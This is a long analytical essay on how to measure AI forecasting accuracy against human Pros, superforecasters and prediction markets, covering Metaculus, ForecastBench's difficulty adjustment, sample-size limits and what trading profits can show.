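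This can happen even if neither team is more accurate. In Q4 2024 the lowest fifth of forecasts averaged 2% for the Pros and 7% for pgodzinai. Suppose the Pros say 2% and the bots say 7% on many questions. The Pros gain 5 points when the event does not happen and lose 125 when it does. If the true chance is 4%, the two teams have the same average score, but the Pros win 96% of the questions.

If the Pros' forecasts were also more extreme than the bots' in 2026, the Pros would tend to win many questions by a little and lose a few by a lot. A count of wins mostly reflects which team's forecast was closer to the outcome on each question, while the score also depends on how much each team risked.

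### Individual Pros and individual bots

When Metaculus ranked people and bots together on the 99 spring questions, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. GreeneiBot2 came tenth and Preseen-Atlas eleventh, just ahead of the remaining Pro. In the previous two comparisons, the Pros had taken the top ten places.

The order within the top group is uncertain. The leading Pro averaged 25.3 peer points per question, with a 95% interval of 18.9 to 31.7, and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5, with an interval of 14.4 to 26.5. The ranking uses total points, which penalises bots that miss questions. Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 questions but averaged 23.2, higher than six of the Pros, with an interval of 11.2 to 35.1. The Pros had discussed the questions together, so their luck was probably correlated, and their nine high places are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be.

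Individual Pros did better than individual bots even though the Pro and bot teams were nearly level, probably because the bots gained more from being combined. GreeneiBot2 alone finished 4.5 points behind the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots were about 2 points behind. On a common scale, the Pros' combined forecast was roughly 2.4 points better than the average Pro, and the bots' combined forecast was roughly 6 points better than the average of the six team members that reached the top 20. The Pros probably gained less because they had already compared notes, which left fewer independent errors for a median to cancel.

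Metaculus found that combined forecasts began to perform worse when the team grew beyond about ten bots, because the additional bots were less accurate. A team of four did best, but the differences among small teams could easily have been due to chance.

### Summer 2026 and claims that AI has caught up

Metaculus (2026) scheduled its next bot tournament to start on 18 May 2026. If that season had about as many shared questions as spring and as much noise, combining the two would lower the smallest detectable gap from about 5 points to 3.6. *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, Metaculus' public benchmark page, says that the Pros have "won every season so far", though for spring 2026 this means only that they scored higher.

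In May 2026, before the spring results were out, *AI Forecasting in 2026* projected that simple bots, which run a single prompt, would overtake the Pros around June 2027. The best of these bots was then about 16 peer points behind the Pros. A team of the best custom-built bots could score much closer to the Pros without contradicting this projection.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claims that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions, and cites the Metaculus Cup as an example. The Cup shows that an AI can finish ahead of individual people. The bots may equal the Pros' combined forecast, but this has not been shown, and they did not finish ahead of it in any of the five seasons with published intervals.

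## ForecastBench and the comparison with superforecasters

Metaculus tests its Pros every season, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, has tested superforecasters only once, in July 2024, and has compared AIs with that result ever since. The institute now tests AIs every two weeks, so the newest systems have answered none of the questions the superforecasters did. In July 2026 it concluded that AI had probably caught up with the superforecasters. To compare the two, it had to correct for how hard each group's questions were, and it had superforecasters' forecasts on only a few dozen resolved market questions.

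### The questions and the July 2024 round

Each round has 500 yes/no questions, half dataset questions and half market questions. Software generates the dataset questions by filling in templates with data from public databases on subjects such as armed conflict, share prices and economic statistics. One example, from Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a particular world record a month later. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

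Forecasters give one probability for each market question but up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. The institute averages the scores for each kind of question separately, then takes the mean of the two averages as the overall score.

For the 2024 round, the institute recruited 39 superforecasters and gave each of them 20 random questions from a set of 200. They had nine days, and from about halfway through they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and about eight on average, and the median became the human benchmark.

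Karger and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.096 for the superforecasters (95% interval 0.076 to 0.116) and 0.122 for the best AI, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (95% interval 0.099 to 0.146). The intervals overlap, but the question-by-question test gave a p-value below 0.001. Claude had seen the market prices, and the best model without them scored 0.136.

These scores cover 422 dataset forecasts and 76 market forecasts. Many market questions were still open, so the researchers scored forecasts on those questions by their distance from the platform's latest crowd forecast. That part of the score measured agreement with the crowd, which isn't quite the same as accuracy.

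*The Copier Line* reports that 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions and 521 dataset questions had resolved by 11 August 2026. The original set had only about 110 dataset questions, so most must appear several times with different dates. These repeats are not independent, since a company's share price after 90 days, for example, is a good guide to its price after 180. If the scores for different dates of the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 521 would count as about 180 independent questions.

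### How the difficulty adjustment works

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the institute's difficulty adjustment for each question as

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

The last term is the same for everyone and only returns the result to the familiar scale. Estimating the difficulty is harder, and the institute does it differently for the two kinds of question.

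For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Subtracting it from the AI's score gives an excess Brier score with the market as the baseline, except that lower is better here. Comparing an AI with the superforecasters therefore means comparing how far each beat the market on its own questions.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model. In this model, each score is the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question's difficulty and random noise. The institute finds the forecaster and question numbers that best fit all the scores.

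Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.12 on the 2024 questions, and an older AI scored 0.16 on the same ones. In a later round, the older AI scored 0.20 and a new AI scored 0.15. The new AI's raw score is worse than the superforecasters', but the two had no questions in common. The older AI did 0.04 worse on the later questions, which suggests that they were harder by that much. Subtracting 0.04 from the new AI's score gives 0.11, which is 0.01 better than the superforecasters' score.

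The errors in the two comparisons combine, so if each has a standard error of 0.01, the result has a standard error of 0.014. Using many older AIs as links averages out some of their luck. However, the institute stops using a model to estimate question difficulty once more than a year has passed since the model's training cutoff. A model from the July 2024 round therefore can't link the superforecasters directly to a system from mid-2026, and the comparison has to pass through at least two generations of models. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged in October 2025 that GPT-4.5, then the best AI, had answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the comparison between them was entirely an extrapolation.

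The method also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone. *The Copier Line* tested this on the market questions and found that when the market's squared error was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. Forecasters therefore get some credit for facing questions on which the market's error is high. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions barely changes their margin over the market, from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

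A difference in time horizon could matter more. The superforecasters' market questions had two years to resolve. Cassi AI's leading entry dates from May 2026, so by August its scored questions could have run for at most three months. If either AIs or people do relatively better on short questions, subtracting the market's error won't remove that advantage.

### Testing the adjustment

The institute checked its method in a simulation, where it knew how good each forecaster really was. The report on this work is *ForecastBench: Updated Ranking Methodology*, and *The Copier Line* gives the results as rank correlations with the true order:

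| Scoring method | Correlation with the true ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score (absolute version) | 0.78 |
| Ordinary Brier score | 0.64 |

This is good evidence for adjusting the scores. But a high correlation across a whole field doesn't mean the order at the top is right. If skill and scores follow a bell curve, scores with a correlation of 0.91 put two randomly chosen forecasters in the right order about 87% of the time. They are much less reliable for two forecasters who are nearly equal, which is the comparison people now care about.

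New systems appear on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after they enter, and on the main tournament leaderboard after 50 days. The institute chose 50 days because rankings had become fairly stable by then, although on market questions only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter stay there.

Early results can change quickly. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April three of them had dropped below the superforecasters, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out.

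### Why the superforecasters' index fell

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index instead of a Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

100 × (1 − √average Brier score).

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The superforecasters' overall Brier score at the time was 0.086, which gives an index of 70.6. A forecaster who gave a probability of 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't would get the same index. It is not the percentage of the time that a forecaster is right.

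The post originally claimed that the index was strictly proper. A reader objected that the square root can make this false, and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed. With a single question and a true chance of 70%, an honest forecast gets an average index of 58, while a forecast of 100% gets 70. With hundreds of questions, the incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears, because the average Brier score is fairly predictable and the square root is almost a straight line over the range where that average is likely to fall. The square root doesn't affect the ranking, since a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

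On market questions, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 on 10 August, though nobody had changed a forecast since July 2024. *The Copier Line* traced the fall to the average difficulty that the adjustment adds back. On their 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted margin was 0.0173. The institute subtracts this margin from the market's average error over all resolved market questions, and that average had risen by 37%.

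| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market's average error over all questions | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' margin | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted Brier score | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The index fell only because the newly added questions were harder for the market. Everyone's score on a given day uses the same average, so that day's ranking is still meaningful, but it isn't meaningful to compare an AI's index in August with the superforecasters' index in April.

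Relative gaps change too. In April, Good Judgment calculated from the published indices that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With the August average, the same difference in accuracy would make the AI's error about 33% larger.

### The claim of July 2026

The gap between the superforecasters and the best AI had been shrinking for two years. The 2024 row below compares raw scores on the same questions. The other two rows compare adjusted scores on different questions, so small changes between rows may come from the difference in method.

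| | Superforecasters | Best AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) | 0.020 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 (Cassi AI and xAI's Grok 4.20) | 0.017 |

In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In March 2026, after the change to the Brier Index, Kučinskas and colleagues moved the date to May 2027. Both groups fitted a straight line to the results of a few leading models, and the switch from score to index accounted for two months of the six-month difference.

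The institute announced in July, before either date, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on the tournament leaderboard. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines several models. It was 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

As with Metaculus's spring result, a high p-value doesn't establish a tie. The institute warned that the human forecasts dated from 2024, that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and that the results could change as more questions resolved. It also noted that the overlapping intervals were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

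Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute gave this result particular weight because these questions often concern one-off events without a long data series. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

### The limit set by the human sample

When two sides answer different questions, their outcome noise doesn't cancel. If the superforecasters have a standard deviation of s₁ per question on n₁ questions, and the AI has s₂ on n₂, the standard error of the difference is

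√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

Having the AI forecast more questions shrinks only the second term. To shrink the first, more of the superforecasters' existing questions must resolve, or the institute must ask the superforecasters new ones.

*The Copier Line* reports that, on the market questions, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354) and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 (0.0055 to 0.0403). Those intervals imply standard errors of about 0.0086 and 0.0089, so the standard error of the difference is 0.0124. The AI's excess score against the superforecasters is therefore +0.005, with a 95% interval from about −0.020 to +0.029.

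A true difference would have to be about 0.035, more than the superforecasters' lead in 2024, for a test to detect it with 80% power. If Cassi's system answered a million more market questions, the smallest detectable difference would still be 0.024. To detect a difference of 0.010, the superforecasters would need to have answered about 330 resolved market questions, even if the AI had answered an unlimited number.

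The 521 dataset results don't remove this limit, because market questions make up half of the overall score, and each resolved market question counts as much as nine dataset results. Even if the dataset half had no noise, the 95% interval for the overall difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters would be about ±0.012. An observed gap of zero would therefore still be consistent with a superforecaster lead of 0.012, more than two-thirds of the gap in March. The July results are good evidence that AI is close to the superforecasters' 2024 standard, but they can't show which is ahead.

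One way to avoid this problem is to run a new AI on the old questions, so that it can be compared with people question by question. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on the July 2024 set. But many of the outcomes were public by the time the system was run. A single news article from after the forecast date could reveal an answer, and a few such leaks would be enough to close a gap of 0.02.

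### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment published the most detailed criticism. It sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments, companies and charities, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but readers can check its main points against the benchmark's design.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared steadily improving AIs with a fixed set of forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. No one disputes the age of those forecasts, which date from 2024. They can still show whether AI has become as accurate as superforecasters were then, but superforecasters who use today's AI tools may well be more accurate. *Not So Fast* is only partly right about how the superforecasters worked, because they could share and discuss forecasts in the second half of the experiment.

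Good Judgment says it normally assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question, twice the average in the 2024 round. Doubling the panel would halve the squared error of the average forecast if the forecasters' errors were independent, but would cut it by only about 6% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. Teamwork and regular updates could easily matter more than the size of the panel, but the 2024 round provides no way to measure their effect.

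Good Judgment also objects that half the score comes from data series that a machine can look up quickly, and that developers have known the question templates for two years. It says some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This is a strong objection to treating the 17 entries on the preliminary leaderboard as evidence of general forecasting skill, but a weaker objection to the market score. Another of its examples, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, is easy to look up afterwards, but forecasting it takes some judgement about form, fitness and opponents.

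Some systems may also be copying the market prices in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The superforecasters saw prices too, but a system that copies them can score well without adding any information of its own.

Another objection, from a survey respondent quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Suppose ten AIs were all 0.010 less accurate than the superforecasters on market questions. If each AI's score were as noisy as Cassi's and their luck were independent, the best of the ten would typically appear to lead the superforecasters by about 0.004, compared with Cassi's measured lead of 0.005.

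Selection is a weaker explanation for the narrowing of the gap since 2024, because the leading model then was also the best of many and still trailed by 0.026. Having several AIs near the top is less reassuring than their number suggests, because all of them are compared with the same human score. On market questions, that score contributes about half the variance in the comparison between Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

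### A new superforecaster round

The institute has announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. If current AIs answer the same questions at the same time, the comparison will no longer need a difficulty adjustment, and much of the noise will cancel. With 200 independent questions and a typical disagreement of 6.5 percentage points, a test could detect a difference of about 0.013 with 80% power, compared with 0.035 for the present comparison on market questions.

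The wait for outcomes could be long, since a third of the 2024 market questions were still open after two years. The new round will produce an answer sooner if the institute chooses questions with short deadlines. Good Judgment expects little from a repeat of the 2024 format and would prefer a continuing contest in which people and AIs update their forecasts on questions that decision-makers have chosen. The company says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that it has invited the leading AI developers to such a contest and that none has replied.

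## Measuring an AI against market prices

Market prices are free to collect and exist for thousands of questions, so an evaluator using them as a baseline doesn't have to recruit human forecasters. Prices are also hard to beat where many people trade. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper in which prices on Kalshi, a US prediction exchange, were about as accurate as Bloomberg's consensus forecasts of inflation and unemployment. But the result of a comparison can depend on which price the evaluator uses, when it was recorded and whether the AI saw it.

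### Which price, and when

An exchange shows several prices for the same contract. Buyers might be offering 55 cents while sellers ask for 65, and the last trade might be a day old. Evaluators can use the midpoint, 60 cents, as the market's probability, but anyone buying immediately has to pay 65. Some "market prices" involve no trading. For example, Metaculus, one of ForecastBench's four sources of market questions, supplies a crowd forecast.

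Comparing an AI's forecast with a market price from even one day earlier can give the AI a false advantage. *AIA Forecaster* gives the example of a market on whether xAI would release its model Grok 4 before the end of 2025. On 27 June, Elon Musk announced that the release was days away, and the price jumped to between 95% and 99%. If the price had been 80% the day before, an AI that read the announcement and answered 97% would beat that old price by 0.039 on the Brier score, even though traders had read the same news.

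ForecastBench uses two market prices for each question. It records one when it builds the question set, ten days before forecasts are due, and shows it to forecasters with the question. It scores them against the other, which is from the due date. *The Copier Line*, whose pseudonymous author recalculated the market results in August 2026 from public data and code, compares the two prices on 3,175 resolved questions. The older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. The difference of 0.0076 is three-quarters of the advantage of an AI that correctly says 70% when the market says 60%. If ForecastBench used the older price as its baseline, an AI could gain that much by looking up the newer one. The Forecasting Research Institute told the author that it uses the due-date price because tournament entries can search the web.

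Leaked articles cause a related problem in backtests. Lightning Rod's *Foresight 32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions* argues that such leaks do less harm when language models receive the same articles, since they all benefit. But traders had to set the market price without those articles, so the leaks can still favor a model over the market.

Showing an AI the market price tests whether it can improve on the price, not how well it forecasts unaided. *AIA Forecaster* reports scores with and without the price for 76 ForecastBench market questions, where lower is better. A language model with no search tool scored 0.116 without the price and 0.103 with it, but the price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by copying the price. With search, the scores were 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, both better than the price alone. However, this was a backtest,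 and the developers estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information.

### The score for copying the price

A forecaster that copies the market price on the due date gets an excess score of zero, and one that copies the older price from the prompt gets −0.0076. *The Copier Line* converts both scores into ForecastBench's Brier Index, as it stood around 11 August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
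|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copies the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's leading entry | 76.6 |

ForecastBench ran its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. Seeing the price raised the index in 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points. Even so, the models would have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged.

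Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than a forecaster who copied the price in the prompt. Another 35 beat that score but not the score for copying the due-date price. An entrant could get an index of 70, not far below the superforecasters' 75.6, without forecasting anything.

Some entries resemble copies of the market price. One leading anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. This doesn't prove that it copied, since good research can lead to the same number, and outside entrants don't publish their prompts. One of the superforecasters wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

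### 527 entries against the market

*The Copier Line* also tests each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. With the false discovery rate limited to 5%, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate.

The test compares the 442 entries with the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price in their prompts. An entry that exactly copied the price in its prompt would score 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, and that gap would probably be statistically significant with a few thousand questions. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or even beaten the price they were shown, although the author describes them as scoring worse than it.

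Before the correction, Cassi's entry and the superforecasters were both significantly ahead of the market, by 0.0220 (p = 0.004) and 0.0173 (p = 0.017). The author counts 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market. Two of them were significantly ahead, about as many as we would expect by luck if all 90 were exactly as accurate as the market.

The argument for giving these two an ordinary, uncorrected test is that other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024, but less so for Cassi. The institute named Cassi's entry in July because it already ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and the August results included the questions that had earned it that rank. If 90 entries were as good as the market and had independent luck, at least one would reach a p-value of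 0.004 or lower about 30% of the time. Questions that resolved after the July announcement would provide a cleaner test.

The size of Cassi's lead is another reason for caution. An AI's expected margin cannot exceed the market's squared error, so a true advantage of 0.022 would mean that due-date prices were typically off by at least 15 percentage points. An advantage of 0.0055, the lower end of the 95% interval, would require an error of only about seven points. Cassi may well be better than the market, but probably by less than it measured.

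### Questions that are nearly settled

About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. These questions increase the total but add little evidence, because detecting a one-point error in such a price takes thousands of questions. Even someone who knew every outcome in advance would improve on the market's Brier score by an average of only 0.03 on events correctly priced at 3%, compared with 0.25 on events correctly priced at 50%.

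Suppose an AI has an advantage of 0.01 on the uncertain half of the questions and copies the price on the rest. Its average advantage is 0.005, and 2,000 questions provide only as much evidence as the 1,000 uncertain ones among them.

The mix of questions also affects the average score. *The Copier Line* groups forecasts by how close the market price was to 50%. Entries did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%, and the average score differed by 0.035 between the closest and farthest groups. Among the 90 strongest entries, the difference was 0.013, still more than half of Cassi's lead. Reporting results separately for each price range would show where an AI's advantage comes from.

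### The AIA Forecaster's live test

The AIA Forecaster's developers sampled 250 open questions from a popular exchange each night from 15 to 21 August 2025. They withheld the prices from the system and blocked the main prediction-market sites. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. On these, the system had a Brier score of 0.1002, compared with 0.1111 for the market. Without search it scored 0.3609, much worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%.

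*AIA Forecaster* acknowledges that 64 markets are too few to distinguish the system from the market. On markets that were still open, the average squared gap between the system's forecast and the price was 0.0522, or a typical disagreement of 23 percentage points. If the 64 resolved markets were similar, then by MacKay's limit the standard error could be as high as 0.029, more than twice the system's lead of 0.0109. Detecting a true lead of that size with 80% power could take as many as 3,450 markets. The 64 may also include markets that resolved early, which can bias the result.

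The same system did worse than the market in a larger backtest. The backtest covered 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded. The system forecast each market at five dates, which gave 1,610 questions. It scored 0.1258 on them and the market scored 0.1106, with a p-value of 0.057. The five forecasts for a market share one outcome, so the set contains much less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would. Leaks would have helped the system but not the market, so they cannot explain why the system did worse.

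### Prophet Arena and the time before resolution

An AI's result against the market also depends on how far ahead it forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models forecast open Kalshi markets at several times before they resolve. The models all receive the same news summary and the latest prices. Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when they forecast well in advance. Close to resolution, the market was more accurate because traders reacted to news faster than the models. Sports made up 76% of the events, and traders can sometimes follow a game while the market is still open.

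The researchers therefore excluded forecasts from the last three hours. They reasoned that these forecasts mainly test access to live information, and the benchmark gives every model the same search results. Excluding them also favours the models over the market, so a claim that an AI beats the market on this benchmark applies only to earlier forecasts.

Over 1,367 events, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a 95% interval of ±0.006. Yang and colleagues give a separate interval for each score, but these are little help in judging a difference of 0.003, because GPT-5 had seen the market price and the two scores probably rose and fell together. If GPT-5's forecasts were typically ten percentage points from the price, the standard error of the difference would be at most 0.0027, and GPT-5's lead would be about one standard error. If they were typically five points away, the lead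 would be at least two standard errors. Yang and colleagues tested 23 models and highlight five, of which GPT-5 was the most accurate, so its score probably also includes some luck.

Prophet Arena also calculates what each model would have earned by betting. It stakes $1 on every contract and buys whichever side the model's forecast favours relative to the price. GPT-5's bets returned an average of 94 cents per dollar, with an interval of about 90 to 99 cents. The bets lost money even though GPT-5's Brier score was at least as good as the market's.

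Profit and the Brier score can disagree partly because every bet stakes the same number of dollars. A dollar buys 50 contracts at two cents each but fewer than two at 60 cents. If the true chance is 3% when the price is 2%, the bet returns an average of $1.50 per dollar, though the Brier margin is 0.0001. If the true chance is 70% when the price is 60%, the average return is $1.17, though the Brier margin is a hundred times larger. Profits and losses therefore depend heavily on long shots that barely affect the Brier score.

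### What trading profit measures

A buyer who pays m dollars for a contract that pays $1 with probability p earns p − m on average, before fees. The AI's forecast affects this profit only by determining which side to buy. Buying is profitable on average if the true chance is above the price, but the AI's expected Brier score is better than the market's only if the true chance is above the midpoint between the price and the AI's forecast. Suppose the market price is 60 cents, the AI's forecast is 90% and the true chance is 65%. The AI earns an average of five cents per contract, but its expected Brier score is 0.06 worse than the market's.

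A reliable profit from trading on an AI's forecasts shows that they contain information the price does not reflect, but the AI can still be less accurate than the market. Suppose the market's typical error is five percentage points, the AI's is ten, and the errors are independent. When the AI and the market disagree, the true chance is on average about a fifth of the way from the price to the AI's forecast. The AI's expected Brier score is 0.0075 worse than the market's, but trading on a 20-point disagreement earns about four cents per contract on average.

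This weaker claim requires less evidence. If the AI's forecast of 70% is correct and the market price is 60 cents, each contract earns ten cents on average, with a standard deviation of about 46 cents. Showing a profit with 80% power takes about 165 independent bets of equal size, a quarter of the 660 questions needed for the Brier comparison.

Trading costs remove some of this advantage. If fees and the gap between buying and selling prices cost two cents per contract, the number of bets needed rises from 165 to about 260. If the market is off by only five points on events near 50%, the same costs raise the number from 785 to about 2,200. If it is off by two points, no profit is left to detect.

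People who lose money also have little reason to publish their results. *AIA Labs*, a web page from Bridgewater, the investment firm that built the AIA Forecaster, claims that the firm's AI systems manage billions of dollars and outperform the market. That could be true, but without a record of the trades, outsiders can't separate the effect of forecasting on returns from the effect of everything else an investment firm does.

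### FutureSearch's 6% gain

The Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch, the AI forecasting company that came fifth in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, gained 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio between June and September. The newspaper presents this as a real-world gain, but it is unclear whether it involved real money, because FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a portfolio of the same size in February 2026 as a simulation with no real trades.

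For its February portfolio, FutureSearch forecast 153 markets and looked for prices at least two percentage points from its forecasts. It found 24 suitable positions and allotted $4,167 to each, then checked how many contracts were on offer at acceptable prices. Only eight positions filled completely, and about half the money stayed unspent. The largest disagreement, 39 points on the number of SpaceX launches in February, received $60 because hardly anyone was selling, though it would have counted more than any other question in a Brier average.

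Because the stakes were unequal, the 24 positions provide only about as much evidence as 14 equal bets. Four of the positions, with 31% of the invested money, concerned the Texas Senate race and would mostly win or lose together. Two more concerned whether Ali Khamenei would remain Iran's supreme leader. If each of these groups counts as one bet, the portfolio is equivalent to between six and seven equal bets.

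To estimate the luck in a 6% gain, we can generously assume that half the portfolio was in 24 equal, independent bets at even odds. A forecaster with no skill would then gain 6% or more about 27% of the time. A 6% gain would need about 270 such bets to be statistically significant. In February FutureSearch hoped for a clear signal within a month or two, and said that about 2.2% a month would be a remarkable return. Gains of that size would be very hard to distinguish from luck in a portfolio like this one.

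A large disagreement can also mean that the AI's forecast and the market price are for different questions. FutureSearch's February list includes two contracts on whether the US will take control of part of Greenland, labelled "Before January 2027" and "Before 2027". The market priced the first at 41% and the second at 15%, while the AI gave 10% and 7%. Traders are unlikely to price the same event at both 41% and 15%, so the rules may differ or one label may be wrong. The first contract was FutureSearch's largest disagreement with the market among the fully filled positions.

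The company sensibly leaves out sports and cryptocurrencies, where specialist traders have better data, and questions whose answers insiders may know. It also excludes prices below 3% or above 97% and markets that resolve within ten days. A gain would therefore be evidence about the remaining markets, not about Kalshi as a whole.

### From $35 to $1.94 million

The Hindustan Times also reports that a developer behind the forecasting startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. The account grew by a factor of about 55,000, or an average of 5% a day.

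Luck is a much weaker explanation for turning $35 into $1.94 million than for the 6% gain. If every price equalled the true chance, a trader's expected final balance would equal the starting balance, whatever the betting strategy. The chance of multiplying the money by 55,000 could then be at most 1 in 55,000, since a higher chance would push the expected balance above the starting balance. For a 6% gain, the limit is 94%. If 100,000 people gambled for the largest possible return, one or two might match this account by luck, but few people bet that way. Unless the account received further deposits, its owner very probably had some advantage over the prices.

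That advantage may not have come from better forecasting. An AI that correctly estimates a 70% chance when the market price is 60%, and always bets the fraction of its money that maximises long-run growth, would need about 500 bets, placed one after another, to reach $1.94 million. That is only two or three a day. But each bet would take a quarter of the account, or $250,000 once the balance reached $1 million. FutureSearch could not place the full $4,167 in 16 of its 24 markets. An account could grow that way only in the largest markets, so many quick trades may be a more likely explanation than a few hundred good forecasts. The newspaper also doesn't establish whether the AI or the developer chose the trades.

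Some traders profit from inside information. Fortune reported that in 2026 US prosecutors charged a soldier who had made $400,000 on Polymarket from bets tied to the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. It also reported that Kalshi accused a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast of insider trading after he made $4,000 with what the exchange called near-perfect success. Nothing in the report on the Preseen developer suggests insider trading, but an account balance alone cannot show how a trader made the profit.

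### What a convincing trading record would contain

A full list of trades, with times, prices, quantities and fees, would help to separate these explanations.

| Source of profit | What the trades would look like |
|---|---|
| Better forecasts | Gains across many unrelated events, which remain if every stake is equal and every purchase is repriced an hour later |
| Faster reaction to news | Gains that mostly disappear when purchases are repriced a few minutes later |
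| Price differences between contracts or exchanges | Offsetting purchases that pay whatever happens |
| Earning the gap between buying and selling prices | Many quick trades and few contracts held until the event resolves |
| Inside information | Very high success on a few events whose outcome somebody already knew |
| Luck | One or two large bets that account for most of the gain |

The trader would also have to disclose every account and deposit, since they could otherwise show one successful account and hide several that failed. To attribute the profit to an AI, readers would need the forecasts it made before each trade, as well as the forecasts nobody traded on. Otherwise the profit could have come from the developer's choice of which forecasts to use. Finally, someone has to name the account before the trading period begins, because one of the best returns on an exchange will look impressive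 whether or not it reflects skill.

With such a record, an evaluator can ignore the stakes and score every forecast against the price at the time. This is possible for one date, because FutureSearch has published its forecasts for all 153 markets from February. In the 30 largest disagreements, the AI and the market were typically about 16 percentage points apart. If they were typically three points apart on the other 123, then by MacKay's rule the AI's average Brier score would have to beat the market's by more than about 0.012 to rule out luck. Even if all 153 of the AI's probabilities were exactly right, its expected lead would be only about 0.006. A reliable test could need up to 1,400 independent questions, or about nine lists of this size with no events in common.

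## Designs that get more evidence from the same questions

A direct comparison between an AI and a good market can take tens of thousands of questions, but an evaluator can instead choose the questions more carefully, ask for more than a yes or no, or test a weaker claim that takes less evidence to establish. All of these designs need assumptions that the direct comparison does not.

### Choosing questions on which the forecasts differ

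A question on which the AI and the baseline agree adds nothing to the test, and the evidence from a question grows with the square of the disagreement. Suppose the market has a typical error of five points and the AI has an independent typical error of four. On questions near 50% where they disagree by d, the AI's expected margin is about 0.22d² and the noise is about d. One ten-point disagreement therefore provides as much evidence as four five-point ones.

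If the errors follow a bell curve, the 20% of questions where the two forecasts differ most contain about 65% of the evidence. Scoring only those questions would require about 12,000 resolved questions instead of 40,000, but finding them would require forecasts on 61,000. That is worthwhile if forecasts are easy to collect and questions take a lot of work to resolve. If the outcomes are available without extra work, as they are on an exchange, leaving questions out only loses evidence. Giving extra weight to large disagreements doesn't help in this example, because the Brier score already gives them the right weight.

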